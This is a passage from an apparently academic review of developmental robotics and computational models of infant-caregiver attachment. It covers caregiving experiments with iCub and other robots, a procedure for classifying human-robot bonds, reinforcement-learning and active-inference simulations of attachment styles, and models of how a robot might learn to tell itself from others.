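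Twenty-six adults each looked after iCub for two twelve-minute sessions. During the middle four minutes of each session, they also had to solve a number puzzle. The robot's settings stayed fixed in one session and adapted in the other, so that its comfort faded more slowly after a period without company. At first it could spend about a minute and a half alone before calling, and after two such adjustments it could spend seven and a half minutes.

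Most people answered most of the calls, and only two ignored them all. Ratings of closeness to the robot rose significantly during the first session, whether or not the robot adapted, and hardly changed after that. When asked which session they preferred, 77 per cent chose the second. People who thought the robot had become more interactive were equally likely to have had the fixed or the adaptive version in the second session.

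Adaptation may not matter much to people, but this was a weak test because the robot adjusted its settings only when comfort crossed a limit, which happened 1.4 times per session on average. Some participants never triggered an adjustment, so the robot's settings were the same both times they met it. The closeness ratings also can't show a bond with this particular iCub, because nobody spent the same amount of time with another one.

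In both experiments the caregiver knew what the robot wanted. In *The Role of the Caregiver's Responsiveness in Affect-Grounded Language Learning* (Lemhaouri, Cohen and Cañamero, 2022), the caregiver has to work this out from the robot's words. The robot needs food, drink and something to play with. When one need becomes urgent, it utters a two-syllable word such as "nana", initially chosen at random. If it says "nana" when hungry and the person offers a drink, it becomes less likely to say "nana" the next time it is hungry. If the person offers a cookie, the hunger subsides and the robot becomes more likely to use that word when hungry. The robot is learning which word gets it food while the person is learning what the word means, so a wrong guess sets both of them back. According to the summary in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026), the robot's learning depended on whether the caregiver's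 responses matched its needs and how closely they followed its words.

*A Human-Robot Mutual Learning System with Affect-Grounded Language Acquisition* (Markelius, Sjöberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which six adults interacted with a simulated robot on a laptop. For three of them, the robot celebrated each satisfied need with a different gesture, wagging its antennae for a toy, moving an arm for food and nodding for a drink. For the other three, it used the same gestures at random. The robot earned more reward on average when the gestures matched the needs, but with three people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. In neither group did the robot settle on a reliable vocabulary within the 13 to 16 rounds. Participants reported feeling fairly happy and in control, and some expressed care for the robot, though one called the exchange "more like a game". *Human-Robot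 Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) uses the same cycle of babbling and guessing.

The words that such a robot and its caregiver settle on are specific to the two of them. A new caregiver would have to start guessing again, so the robot's history with one person has practical consequences, which such a history does not have for the comfort robots. But the robot's vision recognises only the objects it receives, and it would say "nana" to anyone.

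### Four questions about a tie

Studies like these often use the words "bond" and "attachment" for liking, trust or willingness to help. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) proposes reserving both words for ties that meet tests from psychology and biology.

Khan and Blagrove define attachment by its functions, the safe haven and the secure base. An affective social bond is a tie to a particular partner who regulates one's emotional and bodily state, for instance by reducing the release of stress hormones. Somebody may form these ties with different people, relaxing in the company of a friend but running to a sister in an emergency. To tell the two ties apart, Khan and Blagrove ask four questions about a person and a robot.

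| Question | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Is there a tie to classify? | The tie outlasts the novelty, matters to the person, leads them to seek contact, and causes distress when something interrupts it |
| Is it selective? | The person prefers this robot to a matched alternative, ideally an identical unit |
| What does the robot regulate? | A bodily or emotional response changes with this robot present, compared with suitable controls |
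| Does it provide security? | The person seeks this robot under stress, or explores more when it is available |

A relationship counts as an attachment if there is evidence of a tie, selectivity and security, and as an affective social bond if there is evidence of a tie, selectivity and regulation. A tie that has not been tested for selectivity is an "affectional tie", and a selective tie with no evidence of regulation or security is an "affiliative preference". A robot that calms people provides "non-specific regulation" if there is no evidence that the effect depends on that particular unit.

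Selective attachment, meaning attachment to one particular individual, is hard to test with animals because no two are identical. With two identical robots, an experimenter can copy one robot's memory of its owner into the other. If people still prefer the original, they are attached to more than a personality that software can reproduce. AIBO owners showed a similar preference after Sony stopped supporting the robot in 2014, when they paid other firms to keep their own robots running instead of adopting working replacements.

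A preference alone is not enough for a social bond, because a robot can easily produce a preference by remembering a user's name and history. Khan and Blagrove therefore also require a bodily effect that depends on the particular robot. Such an effect is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, but measuring it takes repeated sessions, a source of stress and a second robot for comparison.

They applied the procedure to a table of 16 entries from the published research. Seven had no relationship to classify, mostly because people had met the robot only briefly. Five had an affectional tie, three had non-specific regulation, and one, the AIBO owners, had an affiliative preference. None had an attachment or an affective social bond. The closest result to a safe haven came from an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues, who staged separations and reunions in families' homes and found that children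 touched a robot more during the separation. The experiment did not offer the children a second robot, so they might have responded the same way to any soft robot.

The category "no relationship to classify" can mislead, because it includes studies too short to detect a relationship even if one was forming. Khan and Blagrove also chose the studies as examples and applied their own rules leniently. Two of the relationships they classed as affectional ties involved families who had kept a robot for four years and owners of robot vacuum cleaners, but neither case included an interruption that could have shown whether people became distressed. Stricter classification would only have moved studies into weaker categories, so it remains true that no study in this sample demonstrated attachment.

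The AIBO, iCub and need-guessing experiments are not in the table. By the same rules, they too would have no relationship to classify, because each participant spent less than an hour with the robot. Longer versions would still not have tested for attachment, because the robot was always the one that needed comfort. They could have found an affective social bond if looking after one particular robot calmed the person.

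### One scale or several kinds?

The procedure is partly a reply to *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* by Rabb, Law and colleagues, which places ties on a single scale from weak to strong attachment. Attachment is stronger when more of four features are present and when they are more marked: the robot serves as a secure base, it serves as a safe haven, people stay close to it when distressed, and separation upsets them. Ties between people are at the strong end, followed by ties to pets, with treasured objects towards the weak end. Among robots, the therapeutic seal Paro comes closest to a pet, because it is soft, soothing and always available, and it draws people into conversation. The Roomba vacuum cleaner is useful and always at home, but it offers little to somebody in distress.

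The scale is useful partly because most ties to robots are weak, and a strict definition of attachment would exclude nearly all of them from study. Rabb and colleagues also distinguish the attachment a robot could support, given its abilities, from the attachment people show. A designer can therefore compare how much attachment two robots could support before anyone has lived with either.

Khan and Blagrove object that the parts of a relationship do not vary together. In one of their examples, care home residents' stress hormones improved after two seal robots arrived, but nobody tested whether it mattered which seal a resident held. In another, some bomb-disposal operators wanted their own robot repaired and refused an equivalent replacement, though nobody showed that the robot calmed them. A single scale might put both ties somewhere in the middle, although they have almost nothing in common.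 The procedure gives them different names and identifies the test each still needs, which is selectivity for the seal and regulation for the bomb-disposal robot.

The procedure is therefore better for judging what a study has established. It gives weak ties their own names so that they aren't overlooked, which answers the main argument for the scale. It still involves matters of degree, because researchers must decide how much more time an owner has to spend with one robot than with an identical one before this counts as a preference. Neither approach covers caregiving in much depth. Rabb and colleagues deliberately leave out ties in which the person meets the robot's needs, because they regard a robot's vulnerability as a means to some service for people.

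### Does the robot prefer anyone?

Khan and Blagrove's procedure does not cover attachment in the robot itself, but its questions can also be asked about the robot. The comfort robots use a person much as they would a safe haven and a secure base, but they respond this way to any face or touch they detect. In the museum AIBO, a stroke counted for 0.5 and a face for another 0.5, no matter who provided them, and the iCub did not distinguish between people either. The procedure ties the security functions to a particular figure, so these robots cannot pass its test of security without first passing its test of selectivity. Present evidence suggests that a caregiver gives them non-specific regulation, much as the seal gives its residents.

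The 2014 Nao robot estimated how responsive its caregiver was, which is a rudimentary version of the expectation Ainsworth thought central to attachment. But it kept only one estimate, so if a stranger took over, it would treat the stranger according to the previous person's record. Blanchard and Cañamero's gosling-like robots were more selective, but they would have responded the same way to another object that looked identical to the one they had imprinted on.

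Programming a robot with an attachment "style" does not show that it forms attachments. *Validating a Cortisol-Inspired Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (Mongile, Tanevska and colleagues, 2022) describes two profiles for the iCub robot: an "anxious" one comforted by touch and stressed by its absence, and an "avoidant" one stressed by constant touch. Six women each interacted with the robot, fell silent and expressionless for twenty seconds, and then interacted again. The robot stayed still while an experimenter described what it would have done. The researchers used the recordings to calculate levels of a simulated stress hormone for both profiles. As the settings dictated, levels were higher in the anxious profile when touch was withheld and in the avoidant one when touch was constant. The robot's style was set before it met anyone, unlike the patterns of Ainsworth's infants, which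 had developed over a year with a particular mother.

A test of selectivity would need a robot that can recognise individuals and learn how much each one comforts it. Over many sessions, one person would respond to its calls, while a companion would be in view for just as long but never respond. The robot would then face a table crowded with new objects, with the caregiver on one side and a stranger on the other. Both would respond to any approach with the same touch after the same delay. The experimenter would record whom the robot turned to when its arousal passed the threshold, how far its arousal fell, and how long it explored afterwards. Today's comfort robots should turn to whichever face the camera finds first and calm down equally with either person. A selective robot would pass over the stranger to reach the caregiver, or calm down less if only the stranger was there.

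The silent companion is needed because novelty arouses these robots, so a familiar face may disturb them less than a new one. If the robot sought the companion as readily as the caregiver, it would be showing only a preference for familiar faces. The experimenter should also compare the robot's choices at high and low arousal, since an attachment should matter most when the robot is in distress. The identical responses matter particularly for the need-guessing robot, because a familiar caregiver already knows its words and would otherwise satisfy it faster, even if the robot had no preference.

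Robots allow two further controls that are impossible with infants. The experimenter could train a copy of the robot with the caregiver and stranger in swapped roles, to check whether the robot prefers the caregiver only because its camera detects that face more easily. The experimenter could also erase a trained robot's history, which should remove its preference if the preference came from that history.

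A programmer could make a robot pass most of this test by storing a number for each face and multiplying comfort by that number. If the programmer also chose the numbers, the robot's preference would not be evidence of development. It would be more interesting if the numbers came from the robot's own record of who had answered its calls. Khan and Blagrove cite a project in this direction, in which simulated oxytocin, vasopressin and dopamine alter a robot's social behaviour according to its history with a particular user.

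## How do simulations model the bond between infant and caregiver?

Ainsworth's infants had lived with their mothers for about a year when she tested them, whereas adults looked after the robot iCub for twelve minutes at a time. A simulation can provide a longer history of interaction. In *Simulating variation in infant-caregiver attachment using reinforcement learning* (2025), Zhou, Doyle and colleagues put each simulated infant through 10,000 episodes of 500 steps, or five million decisions, with a caregiver whose caregiving style never changed. They could then change either the infant or the caregiver while keeping the other the same.

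Simulations let researchers vary the caregiver's sensitivity and the infant's temperament separately. Observing families, as Ainsworth did, cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Programmes that train parents to be more sensitive are slow and expensive, and researchers learn little from them about what the infant has learned. A programmer also has to define "sensitive" exactly, usually by reducing it to a number. However, a simulation shows only that a mechanism could produce a pattern, and several different mechanisms may be able to produce the same one.

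### A safe distance

In the mid-2000s, Dean Petters implemented Bowlby's control system in software, with an infant agent and a carer agent that move around a virtual space. According to Hiolle and colleagues, the infant's Anxiety variable rises when its situation seems unfamiliar or unsafe, and its Warmth variable registers good interactions with the carer. The infant has several goals, including closeness, exploration and physical need, and pursues whichever has the highest activation. If anxiety has the highest activation, the infant tries to reach its carer. The carer's sensitivity, a fixed number, determines whether the carer then provides warmth and relieves the anxiety.

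In *A New Direction for Attachment Modelling*, Petters simulates an infant that learns a "safe-range", the distance from its carer beyond which its goal of closeness becomes active. An infant whose carer has responded promptly and sensitively learns a large safe-range, while one whose carer has responded slowly learns a small one, so it becomes anxious more often and takes longer to calm down at reunions. Petters let each infant build up this history of care in a simulated home and then put it through a simulated Strange Situation.

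This rule is the opposite of the one used by the adaptive Nao, which called more often after good care, and it agrees better with Bell and Ainsworth's finding that infants with responsive mothers came to cry less. A single learned distance can separate calm infants from anxious ones, but avoidance is hard to explain this way, because an infant with a neglectful carer should seek closeness more. Cittern, Nolte and colleagues (2018), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivators of attachment under active inference*, report that Petters had two additional mechanisms to explain avoidance. In one, another process inhibits the infant's goal of security. In the other, the infant remembers earlier rejections and decides against approaching.

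In Petters's simulation, each anxious episode changes the safe-range, and the safe-range determines when the next episode begins, so small early differences can grow. Petters found that this feedback drove pairs away from their starting conditions towards very secure or very insecure interaction. The carer responded only to signals above a certain strength, and the outcome switched from one to the other at a critical value of that threshold. If real families worked like this, a mother's average sensitivity would predict her infant's security only loosely. The observed correlation of 0.24 is consistent with this, but also with many other explanations.

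A single distance also leaves out most of what happened between the two agents. Petters therefore began to store each anxious episode along with its context, aiming eventually to reproduce a list of 90 descriptions that psychologists use to observe young children at home. Petters judged that an extended version of the program could reproduce 20 of them, and that 35 were well beyond it, including one of a child who notices that its mother is upset and tries to comfort her. The remaining 35 were fillers unrelated to attachment.

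### Opioids, arousal and temperament

Stevens and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Systems Model of Infant Attachment*, modeled attachment as the interaction of two chemical systems in the infant's body. One is based on opioids and makes the infant seek closeness. The other is an arousal system based on norepinephrine, a chemical involved in alertness. The caregiver and the surroundings affect both. Differential equations specify how fast each quantity is rising or falling given the present values of the others, so a computer can follow the infant's state from moment to moment. According to Hiolle and colleagues, equations of this type include the strength and duration of the opioids' effects, the caregiver's responsiveness and the frequency of interaction. When comfort is missing, the lack of opioids makes the infant search for the caregiver.

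In this model, secure, avoidant and ambivalent infants differ by constitution in how sensitive they are to opioids and arousal, whereas Petters's infants diverged because of how their carers treated them. Both models reproduce the organised patterns of attachment, so this doesn't show which explanation is right.

Zhou and colleagues varied both the caregiver's behaviour and the infant's ability to calm itself. Their simulated infant lives on a line of ten cells with the caregiver at one end. Exploring brings more reward the further the infant goes, but the risk of a distressing event also grows with distance, and the penalty for distress increases the longer it lasts. The infant learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to favour those followed by more reward. One caregiver always comforted an infant that came back, one always punished it, and an inconsistent one had a 10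 per cent chance of comforting it at each step and otherwise ignored it. The infants' chance of calming down unaided at each step ranged from 2 to 20 per cent. Each of the 27 combinations was run ten times, giving 270 infants.

Among infants that were poor at calming themselves, the caregiver's behaviour had the expected effect. Those with a comforting caregiver explored and came back when distressed. Those with an inconsistent one spent longer waiting beside it, and those with a punishing one explored cautiously and kept away from it when distressed. Infants with more than about a 9 per cent chance of calming down at each step stayed far from the caregiver however it behaved, because they could calm down quickly on their own. An infant with a 2 per cent chance takes 50 steps on average to calm down, while one with a 20 per cent chance takes five, fewer than it needs to walk back from the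 seventh cell.

Different combinations of infant and caregiver also led to much the same behaviour. Some infants with comforting caregivers could not be told apart from infants with inconsistent ones by their average positions. Even in a world of ten cells, a psychologist who saw only where these infants went could not have worked out what care they had received.

### Approaching to find out

Cittern and colleagues used active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception, learning and action all serve to keep an organism's sensations close to the ones it expects. Their simulated infant has a model of the hidden causes of its sensations. For example, the hidden cause of a fall in stress might be the caregiver's attentive mood. The model also includes the infant's preferences, by treating low stress as something the infant expects. When a sensation differs from what the infant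 expects, it can revise its beliefs or act to change the sensation. The infant minimises free energy, which is an upper limit on how surprising its sensations are under its model.

The infant compares possible actions by how closely the likely sensations match its preferred ones and by how much it would learn about the hidden causes of its sensations. Cittern and colleagues call this expected learning epistemic value. The infant can still choose an action that probably brings no comfort if it would reduce uncertainty enough.

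The infant can seek its caregiver openly, seek in a guarded way, or avoid. If the caregiver attends, open seeking lowers stress by 2 and guarded seeking lowers it by 0.75. If the caregiver ignores the infant, open seeking raises stress by 2 and guarded seeking raises it by 0.9. Avoiding leaves stress unchanged. The caregiver attends with a fixed probability, and the infant's best choice follows from these numbers. The table's information column gives the epistemic value of either kind of seeking, in the same units as the comfort. Avoiding has no epistemic value because it feels the same whatever mood the caregiver is in.

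| Chance that the caregiver attends | Expected comfort from seeking | From guarded seeking | From avoiding | Information from approaching | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.60 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.33 | Seek |
| 40% | −0.40 | −0.24 | 0 | 0.67 | Guarded seek |
| 10% | −1.60 | −0.74 | 0 | 0.33 | Avoid |

These choices match the simulations, in which the three caregivers produced secure, ambivalent and avoidant behaviour. In the middle row, though, the infant of the inconsistent caregiver would stay away if it sought only comfort. It approaches out of curiosity, because it is so uncertain what the caregiver will do. Other payoffs would make guarded seeking worthwhile for comfort alone, but not the ones Cittern and colleagues used in their main simulations. This infant does not seem much like Ainsworth's ambivalent infants, who were intensely distressed and wanted to be held.

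Cittern and colleagues also started the simulated infants with no information about the caregiver, equivalent to assuming a 50 per cent chance of attention, and let them learn over 500 episodes of four exchanges each. All of them began by seeking, and those with the responsive caregiver continued to do so. With the inconsistent caregiver, they switched between actions for a while and then settled on guarded seeking. With the unresponsive one, they went through a period of guarded seeking before learning to avoid. Psychologists could look for this intermediate period in real infants.

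Cittern and colleagues then added disorganised attachment, which psychologists identified after Ainsworth's three patterns. Disorganised infants lack a coherent strategy and may run to the caregiver, then abruptly pull away. Psychologists have linked this pattern to maltreatment and to frightening behaviour by the caregiver. Mothers of these infants also send more contradictory signals than other mothers, such as inviting the child over and then backing off.

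In the model, the caregiver gave the infant a cue before each response. A caregiver that attended only 5 per cent of the time but gave accurate cues produced an avoidant infant. When the same caregiver sometimes gave an inviting cue before ignoring the infant, the infant mixed avoidance and guarded seeking in roughly equal amounts within an episode. The paper defines this setting as one where 40 per cent of the cues before ignoring were false, although it gives the figure as 60 per cent at one point. Both infants came to expect little comfort from approaching, but the misled infant never became sure what would happen next, so approaching still had value as a source of information.

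False or ambiguous cues had the opposite effect when the caregiver attended 40 per cent of the time. The infant settled into ambivalence with these cues but showed no organised pattern with honest ones. This result may reflect the measure more than infant behaviour, because Cittern and colleagues judged organisation by how consistently the infant chose one action. An infant that sensibly approached when invited and otherwise kept its distance would be rated as poorly organised.

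In *The attachment control system and computational modeling*, Petters (2019) suggests another way that unpredictable care could disorganise an infant. In this account, several decision systems in the brain can each direct behaviour, and the one with the least uncertainty about its performance takes control. If experience is unpredictable enough, the uncertainty is too high for any system to keep control, and behaviour becomes incoherent. Neither proposal includes fear, although the usual explanation is that the child is frightened of the person it would normally run to. Cittern and colleagues' model also leaves out exploration because its infant is always under stress, so it represents the caregiver as a safe haven but not as a secure base.

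### A parent and an infant with different knowledge

The caregivers in all these models follow fixed rules and learn nothing about the infant. *Dynamic Representational Synchrony through Collective Predictive Coding* (Tsubamoto and Horii, 2026) describes a simulated infant and caregiver that both learn. The two agents have to work together to keep the infant's body in a comfortable state (homeostasis).

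That state is a position on a grid of six levels of energy by six levels of body temperature, with the most comfortable cells in the middle. The pair can choose from five actions.

| Action | Energy | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | Falls by 1 | Falls by 1 |
| Warm | Falls by 1 | Rises by 1 |
| Eat | Rises by 2 | 20% chance of drifting |
| Play | Falls by 1 | 20% chance of drifting |
| Sleep | No change | 20% chance of drifting |

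When the temperature drifts, a cool infant gets cooler and a warm one gets warmer. Only warming or cooling the infant can correct this. Both use energy, which only eating restores, so the order of actions matters. If energy and temperature are both at 1, warming the infant at once uses up its last unit of energy. Feeding it first raises energy to 3, and warming it then leaves both at 2, close to the middle of the grid. However, the temperature may drop further during the feed.

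The parent knows from the start what each action does to a body, but has to learn which state usually goes with each of this infant's cues, such as crying or rooting for the breast. The infant senses its own state directly, but has to learn that eating will cure hunger and that a blanket will warm it. The parent learns by counting which cues accompany which states, and the infant by counting which state follows which action. Both start with equal counts, so they initially treat every possibility as equally likely.

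To choose an action, the two agents exchange signs. Each agent scores the five actions by expected free energy, as in active inference, and turns the scores into probabilities. One of them, the speaker, picks a sign at random according to its own probabilities and proposes it. The listener compares the proposed sign with the one it would replace and accepts with probability

min(1, P(new sign) / P(current sign)),

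where both probabilities are the listener's own. The agents then swap roles. This is the Metropolis–Hastings naming game, named after a standard statistical method for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to calculate directly.

Suppose the current sign is "sleep" and the two agents have the following probabilities. For brevity, the example gives no weight to cooling or warming.

| Sign | Infant | Parent | Infant × parent | Share of the total |
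|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 38% |
| Sleep | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Play | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 6% |

If the infant proposes "eat", the parent accepts with probability 0.2/0.6, or one in three. If the current sign had been "play", the parent would have been certain to accept "eat", because it rates the two equally. If the parent proposed "sleep" in place of "eat", the infant would accept half the time, because its ratio is 0.3/0.6.

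If the agents kept exchanging proposals while their beliefs stayed fixed, they would arrive at each sign in the proportions shown in the last column. Those proportions combine both agents' judgements, although neither agent sees the other's probabilities. The speaker proposes the signs it favours more often, so its judgement is already in the proposal and the listener only has to add its own. In the simulation, the agents act after each exchange instead of waiting for the proportions to settle, so they match these proportions only roughly.

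Tsubamoto and Horii compared this negotiation with two one-sided arrangements. In one, the infant always accepted the parent's proposals, and the parent rejected any of the infant's that differed from its own. The other reversed these roles. They ran ten trials of 1,000 iterations for each arrangement. In each iteration, the pair took two actions, one with each agent as speaker.

The infant stayed most comfortable when the two agents negotiated, less so when the parent led, and least when the infant led. Tsubamoto and Horii state this order in the text but show the size of the differences only in a chart. The infant's lead probably came last because the infant had to learn by trial what each action did. Negotiation may have done better than the parent's lead because the infant notices at once when its temperature drifts and can then object to the parent's plan. A further condition, in which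 the listener accepted proposals at random but at the same overall rate, would help to test this. If negotiation still did better, its advantage would have to come from the listener's judgement and not merely from mixing two agents' suggestions.

### Agreement about a body

At every step, each agent has a set of probabilities for where the infant's body is on the grid. Tsubamoto and Horii emphasise that the two agents' beliefs became nearly identical after about 20 iterations, when the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them came close to zero. This measure is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The agents' learning took much longer, and the errors in the parent's record of cues and in the infant's record of what sleep does became small only at about 500 iterations.

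The parent could agree with the infant so early because it relied on what the pair had just done and how that affects a body, rather than on the cues. For example, an infant that has just eaten is unlikely to be short of energy, no matter how it cries.

The agreement broke down briefly whenever the temperature drifted, because the infant felt the change while the parent still favoured the 80 per cent chance that nothing had happened. Tsubamoto and Horii also shuffled the infant's beliefs into a random order and compared them with the parent's over iterations 20 to 50. The total divergence was much larger than with the original order, so the agents were following the same changes at the same time rather than merely settling on similar averages.

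Tsubamoto and Horii call this dynamic synchrony and offer it as a computational counterpart to the synchrony found in simultaneous brain recordings of a parent and child, though they do not claim to have simulated brain activity. The shuffling test has a more basic limitation. Both agents estimate the state of the same body and know which actions the pair has taken, so they would have good reason to agree even if they never negotiated. Tsubamoto and Horii report the agreement only for negotiating pairs. Measuring it when the parent leads, or when the parent only watches, would show how much the exchange of signs contributes.

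The simulation also gives both agents several things that a real pair would have to work out. They have the same preferences, so the parent wants exactly what suits the infant's body and has no hunger or tiredness of its own. They both know which single action each sign stands for and can disagree only about what to do, whereas the robot that said "nana" had to establish with its caregiver what its words meant. The infant's sensation and the parent's cue also use the same code, with one value for each cell of the grid, so the parent receives as much information as the infant and only has to learn how to read it. A real cry is far less specific, since a hungry baby and a cold one may sound alike. Tsubamoto and Horii acknowledge all three simplifications and plan to let the agents learn their preferences and the meanings of their signs.

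This kind of agreement is different from attachment. The infant has only one possible partner, faces no threat and has nowhere to explore, so the simulation cannot show whether the infant would prefer one caregiver or use that caregiver as a safe haven or secure base. The timing suggests that the infant would have no such preference, because the agents agreed long before the parent had learned this particular infant's cues. A new parent with the same general knowledge of bodies should therefore reach agreement about as quickly, and the infant would lose little if the parent were replaced.

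The infant's running estimate of its body's state is also different from a representation of itself. The parent has an estimate of the same body in the same form. When the divergence between the two estimates is zero, they are identical, and nothing in either marks the body as "mine" or "yours". They differ most just after the temperature drifts, when the infant has felt something that the parent has not yet inferred. An infant that registered this mismatch would have some evidence that its sensations are separate from what its parent believes. In the simulation, however, neither agent has access to the other's estimate, so only the experimenters can see the mismatch.

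## How might a robot come to tell itself from others?

In the simulation of a parent and infant that learned together, neither agent could detect when its estimate of the infant's body differed from the other's. To tell itself from its caregiver, an agent needs a signal of its own that differs between its actions and someone else's. Researchers have looked for that signal in the timing of movements, the sense of joint position, and touch.

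### From banging a toy to make-believe

Asada chose timing. His developmental sequence, published in 2014, starts with an infant or robot that bangs, knocks and reaches for objects, so that its movements fall into rhythm with theirs. It learns to tune this rhythm and to predict the next beat. When two rhythms have the same speed, their phase difference measures how far one lags behind the other:

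phase difference = 360° × delay / length of one cycle

If a rattle sounds at the moment the infant shakes it, the phase difference is zero, and Asada calls the two entrained. He suggests that rhythmic activity in nerve cells could be the mechanism. An infant at this stage has only the ecological self.

A caregiver can then join in by deliberately matching the infant's rhythm. Drawing on the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff's "like me" hypothesis, Asada expects the infant to treat the caregiver's actions as its own at first. This confusion ends partly because the caregiver gradually helps less, and partly because the infant's senses and muscle control mature enough for it to notice the difference. The two can now take turns, for example by throwing a ball back and forth. If each throws every four seconds, two seconds after the other, the phase difference is 180 degrees. To keep the game going,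 the infant has to detect this phase difference and hold back its own movement while the caregiver acts, which Asada calls inhibition. He thinks an infant capable of inhibition has an interpersonal self.

Finally, the child learns to choose what to synchronise with. It can switch roles from thrower to catcher. It can also stop synchronising with one partner and start with another, because the first has suddenly left or the second is more interesting. Asada believes that the same skill lets a child take a pretend role and synchronise with imaginary things, such as food. He calls the self that appears in this kind of play the social self.

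Entrainment remains central throughout, while inhibition and then switching give the child more control over it. Asada writes in one place that these extra structures "are added", and in another that they should emerge from the earlier stages. The difference matters to anyone trying to build the sequence in a robot. If a programmer gives a drumming robot a turn-taking module, the result shows nothing about development. It would be evidence for Asada's account if a robot without that module started to hold back after practising with a person.

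An infant cannot tell from alternation alone that someone else is there. A toy hanging on a string swings back half a cycle after the infant pushes it, so it too is 180 degrees out of phase. Unlike the toy, a person adjusts to the infant, for instance by waiting when the infant is slow. Asada's sequence relies on caregivers to adjust in this way but does not explain how the infant would notice.

### From keeping time to sharing feelings

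Asada also treats shared emotion as a kind of synchrony. Two individuals are synchronised if they are in the same emotional state, and desynchronised if one perceives the other's state but feels something different. This lets him pair each gain in control over synchrony with a form of empathy or a related emotion.

| Development of the self | Control over synchrony | Paired ability |
|---|---|---|
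| No separation between self and other | Automatic matching | Emotional contagion |
| Growing separation between self and other | Matching the state of a separate individual | Emotional and cognitive empathy |
| An established sense of being the one who acts | Inhibition of matching | Sympathy and compassion |
| A view of oneself as if from outside | Two different states within one individual | Enjoyment of sad music |
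| A self that extends to one's group | Matching within the group, but not with rivals | Envy and schadenfreude |

Someone who sympathises with a distressed friend perceives the distress but does not fully share it. Asada explains this by inhibition. When a person enjoys sad music, he says, an "objective" self perceives the sadness while a "subjective" self feels pleasure. In envy and schadenfreude, a person first matches the other's emotion and then switches to the opposite one, because the other belongs to a rival group.

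The table has more steps than Asada's three selves, and he pairs them unevenly. He places contagion, both kinds of empathy, and the beginnings of sympathy in the period when the infant is learning to take turns with a caregiver. He pairs no emotional step with the infant alone with its rattle.

The argument also depends on using "synchrony" in two senses. An experimenter can measure the phase difference between two people drumming together, but two people who are both sad have no phase difference to measure. Holding back a drumbeat so that a partner can play and staying calm beside a grieving friend may both require inhibition, but they could easily be separate skills. Asada's main evidence for a link between movement and feeling is that more empathic people unconsciously mimic others more. This supports a connection between mimicry and empathy, but it is little evidence about inhibition.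 A robot could provide a better test. If one skill underlies both, a robot that has learned to take turns should also become better at resisting emotional contagion, without any training on emotions.

Nobody had built such a robot when Asada proposed the sequence, and he wrote that a computational model of the whole process did "not yet exist". In *Why Not Artificial Sympathy?*, Asada, Nagai and Ishihara (2012) had planned to join a model of self–other distinction to one that linked facial expressions to internal states, and to put both into Affetto, a robot that looks like a child of one or two. They also thought a robot needed a concept of self and others before it could share an emotional state with a person. Asada's later sequence partly reverses this order, because emotional contagion, which is a form of sharing, comes before any distinction between self and other.

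Researchers still seem to have built only parts of the sequence. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, Lim and Yalçin (2026) review empathy in robots and virtual characters. They cite Asada's work as a foundation and describe a 2015 robot that learned from caregivers as "a basic version" of a feeling, empathetic robot. They think fuller emotional development would require extensive learning from the ground up.

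### Learning through blurred eyes

Roboticists have worked out in most detail the period when an infant takes its caregiver's actions for its own and later separates them. Nagai, Kawai and Asada (2011), in *Emergence of mirror neuron system*, proposed that poor eyesight helps this process. Mirror neurons, discovered in macaque monkeys, respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform it. One theory holds that this link forms by association, when an individual repeatedly sees an action while performing it. Nagai and colleagues objected that the existing model of this association used such simplified sensory input that it could not tell self from other. They gave their robot blurred vision and sharpened it over time.

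A designer set the timetable for that improvement, but Kawai, Nagai and Asada (2012), in *Perceptual Development Triggered by its Self-Organization in Cognitive Learning*, made the pace depend on the robot's own learning. They compared the result with fixed timetables and with sharp vision from the start. Their robot was M3-Neony, an infant-like humanoid with cameras in its eyes, which sat facing an experimenter. Both could make six gestures: waving the left arm, the right arm or both, either up and down or from side to side. Each picked gestures at random, and the experimenter moved two to three seconds after the robot. The robot's head was fixed, so it saw the experimenter's whole upper body but only the arms of its own. Kawai and colleagues collected 120 sets of visual data in advance and ran the learning on these recordings.

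Software first measures the direction and size of the movement at each point in the image. It then blurs this information over direction, space and time. The blur gives a movement at z the following weight at a nearby point z′:

weight = exp(−½ × [(z − z′) / width]²)

width = Z − (Z − 1) × ψ

Z is the number of frames in the recording for blurring over time, and the width or height of the picture for blurring over space. The number ψ represents the maturity of the robot's vision and rises from 0 to 1. When ψ is 0, the blur is as wide as the whole recording, so a movement at the start still has 61 per cent of its full weight at the end, and the experimenter's delay hardly shows. When ψ is 1, the blur is one frame wide, about a thirtieth of a second, and a movement three frames away has only 1 per cent of its full weight. Blurring over space similarly hides the movements of the experimenter's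 head and torso.

The program groups similar-looking movements into clusters. At each step it strengthens the connection between the cluster in view and the command the robot is carrying out. While vision is blurred, a waving right arm falls into the same cluster whoever is waving it. When vision sharpens, this cluster splits into one for the robot's arm and one for the experimenter's, and both inherit its connections. The sight of the experimenter waving therefore stays linked to the robot's command for waving.

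A simplified count shows why this works. Suppose the robot sees each gesture ten times in its own arms and ten times in the experimenter's. Whenever it sees its own right arm wave, it is carrying out the matching command, so that connection gains 10 over the ten sightings. When it sees the experimenter's right arm wave, it could be carrying out any of the six commands, so each connection gains about 1.7. With blurred vision, all these sightings go into one cluster, which ends up with 11.7 for the matching command and 1.7 for each of the others. With sharp vision, the experimenter's gesture goes into a separate cluster with 1.7 for all six commands, so the robot hasn't learned which command matches it.

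Kawai and colleagues similarly found that a robot with sharp vision from the start formed strong connections between its commands and the sight of its own gestures, but not the experimenter's. Robots whose vision improved gradually could form both. The researchers compared the versions over 20 runs each, dividing the average strength of the correct connections to the experimenter's gestures by the average strength of the rest. They give the ratios only in a chart.

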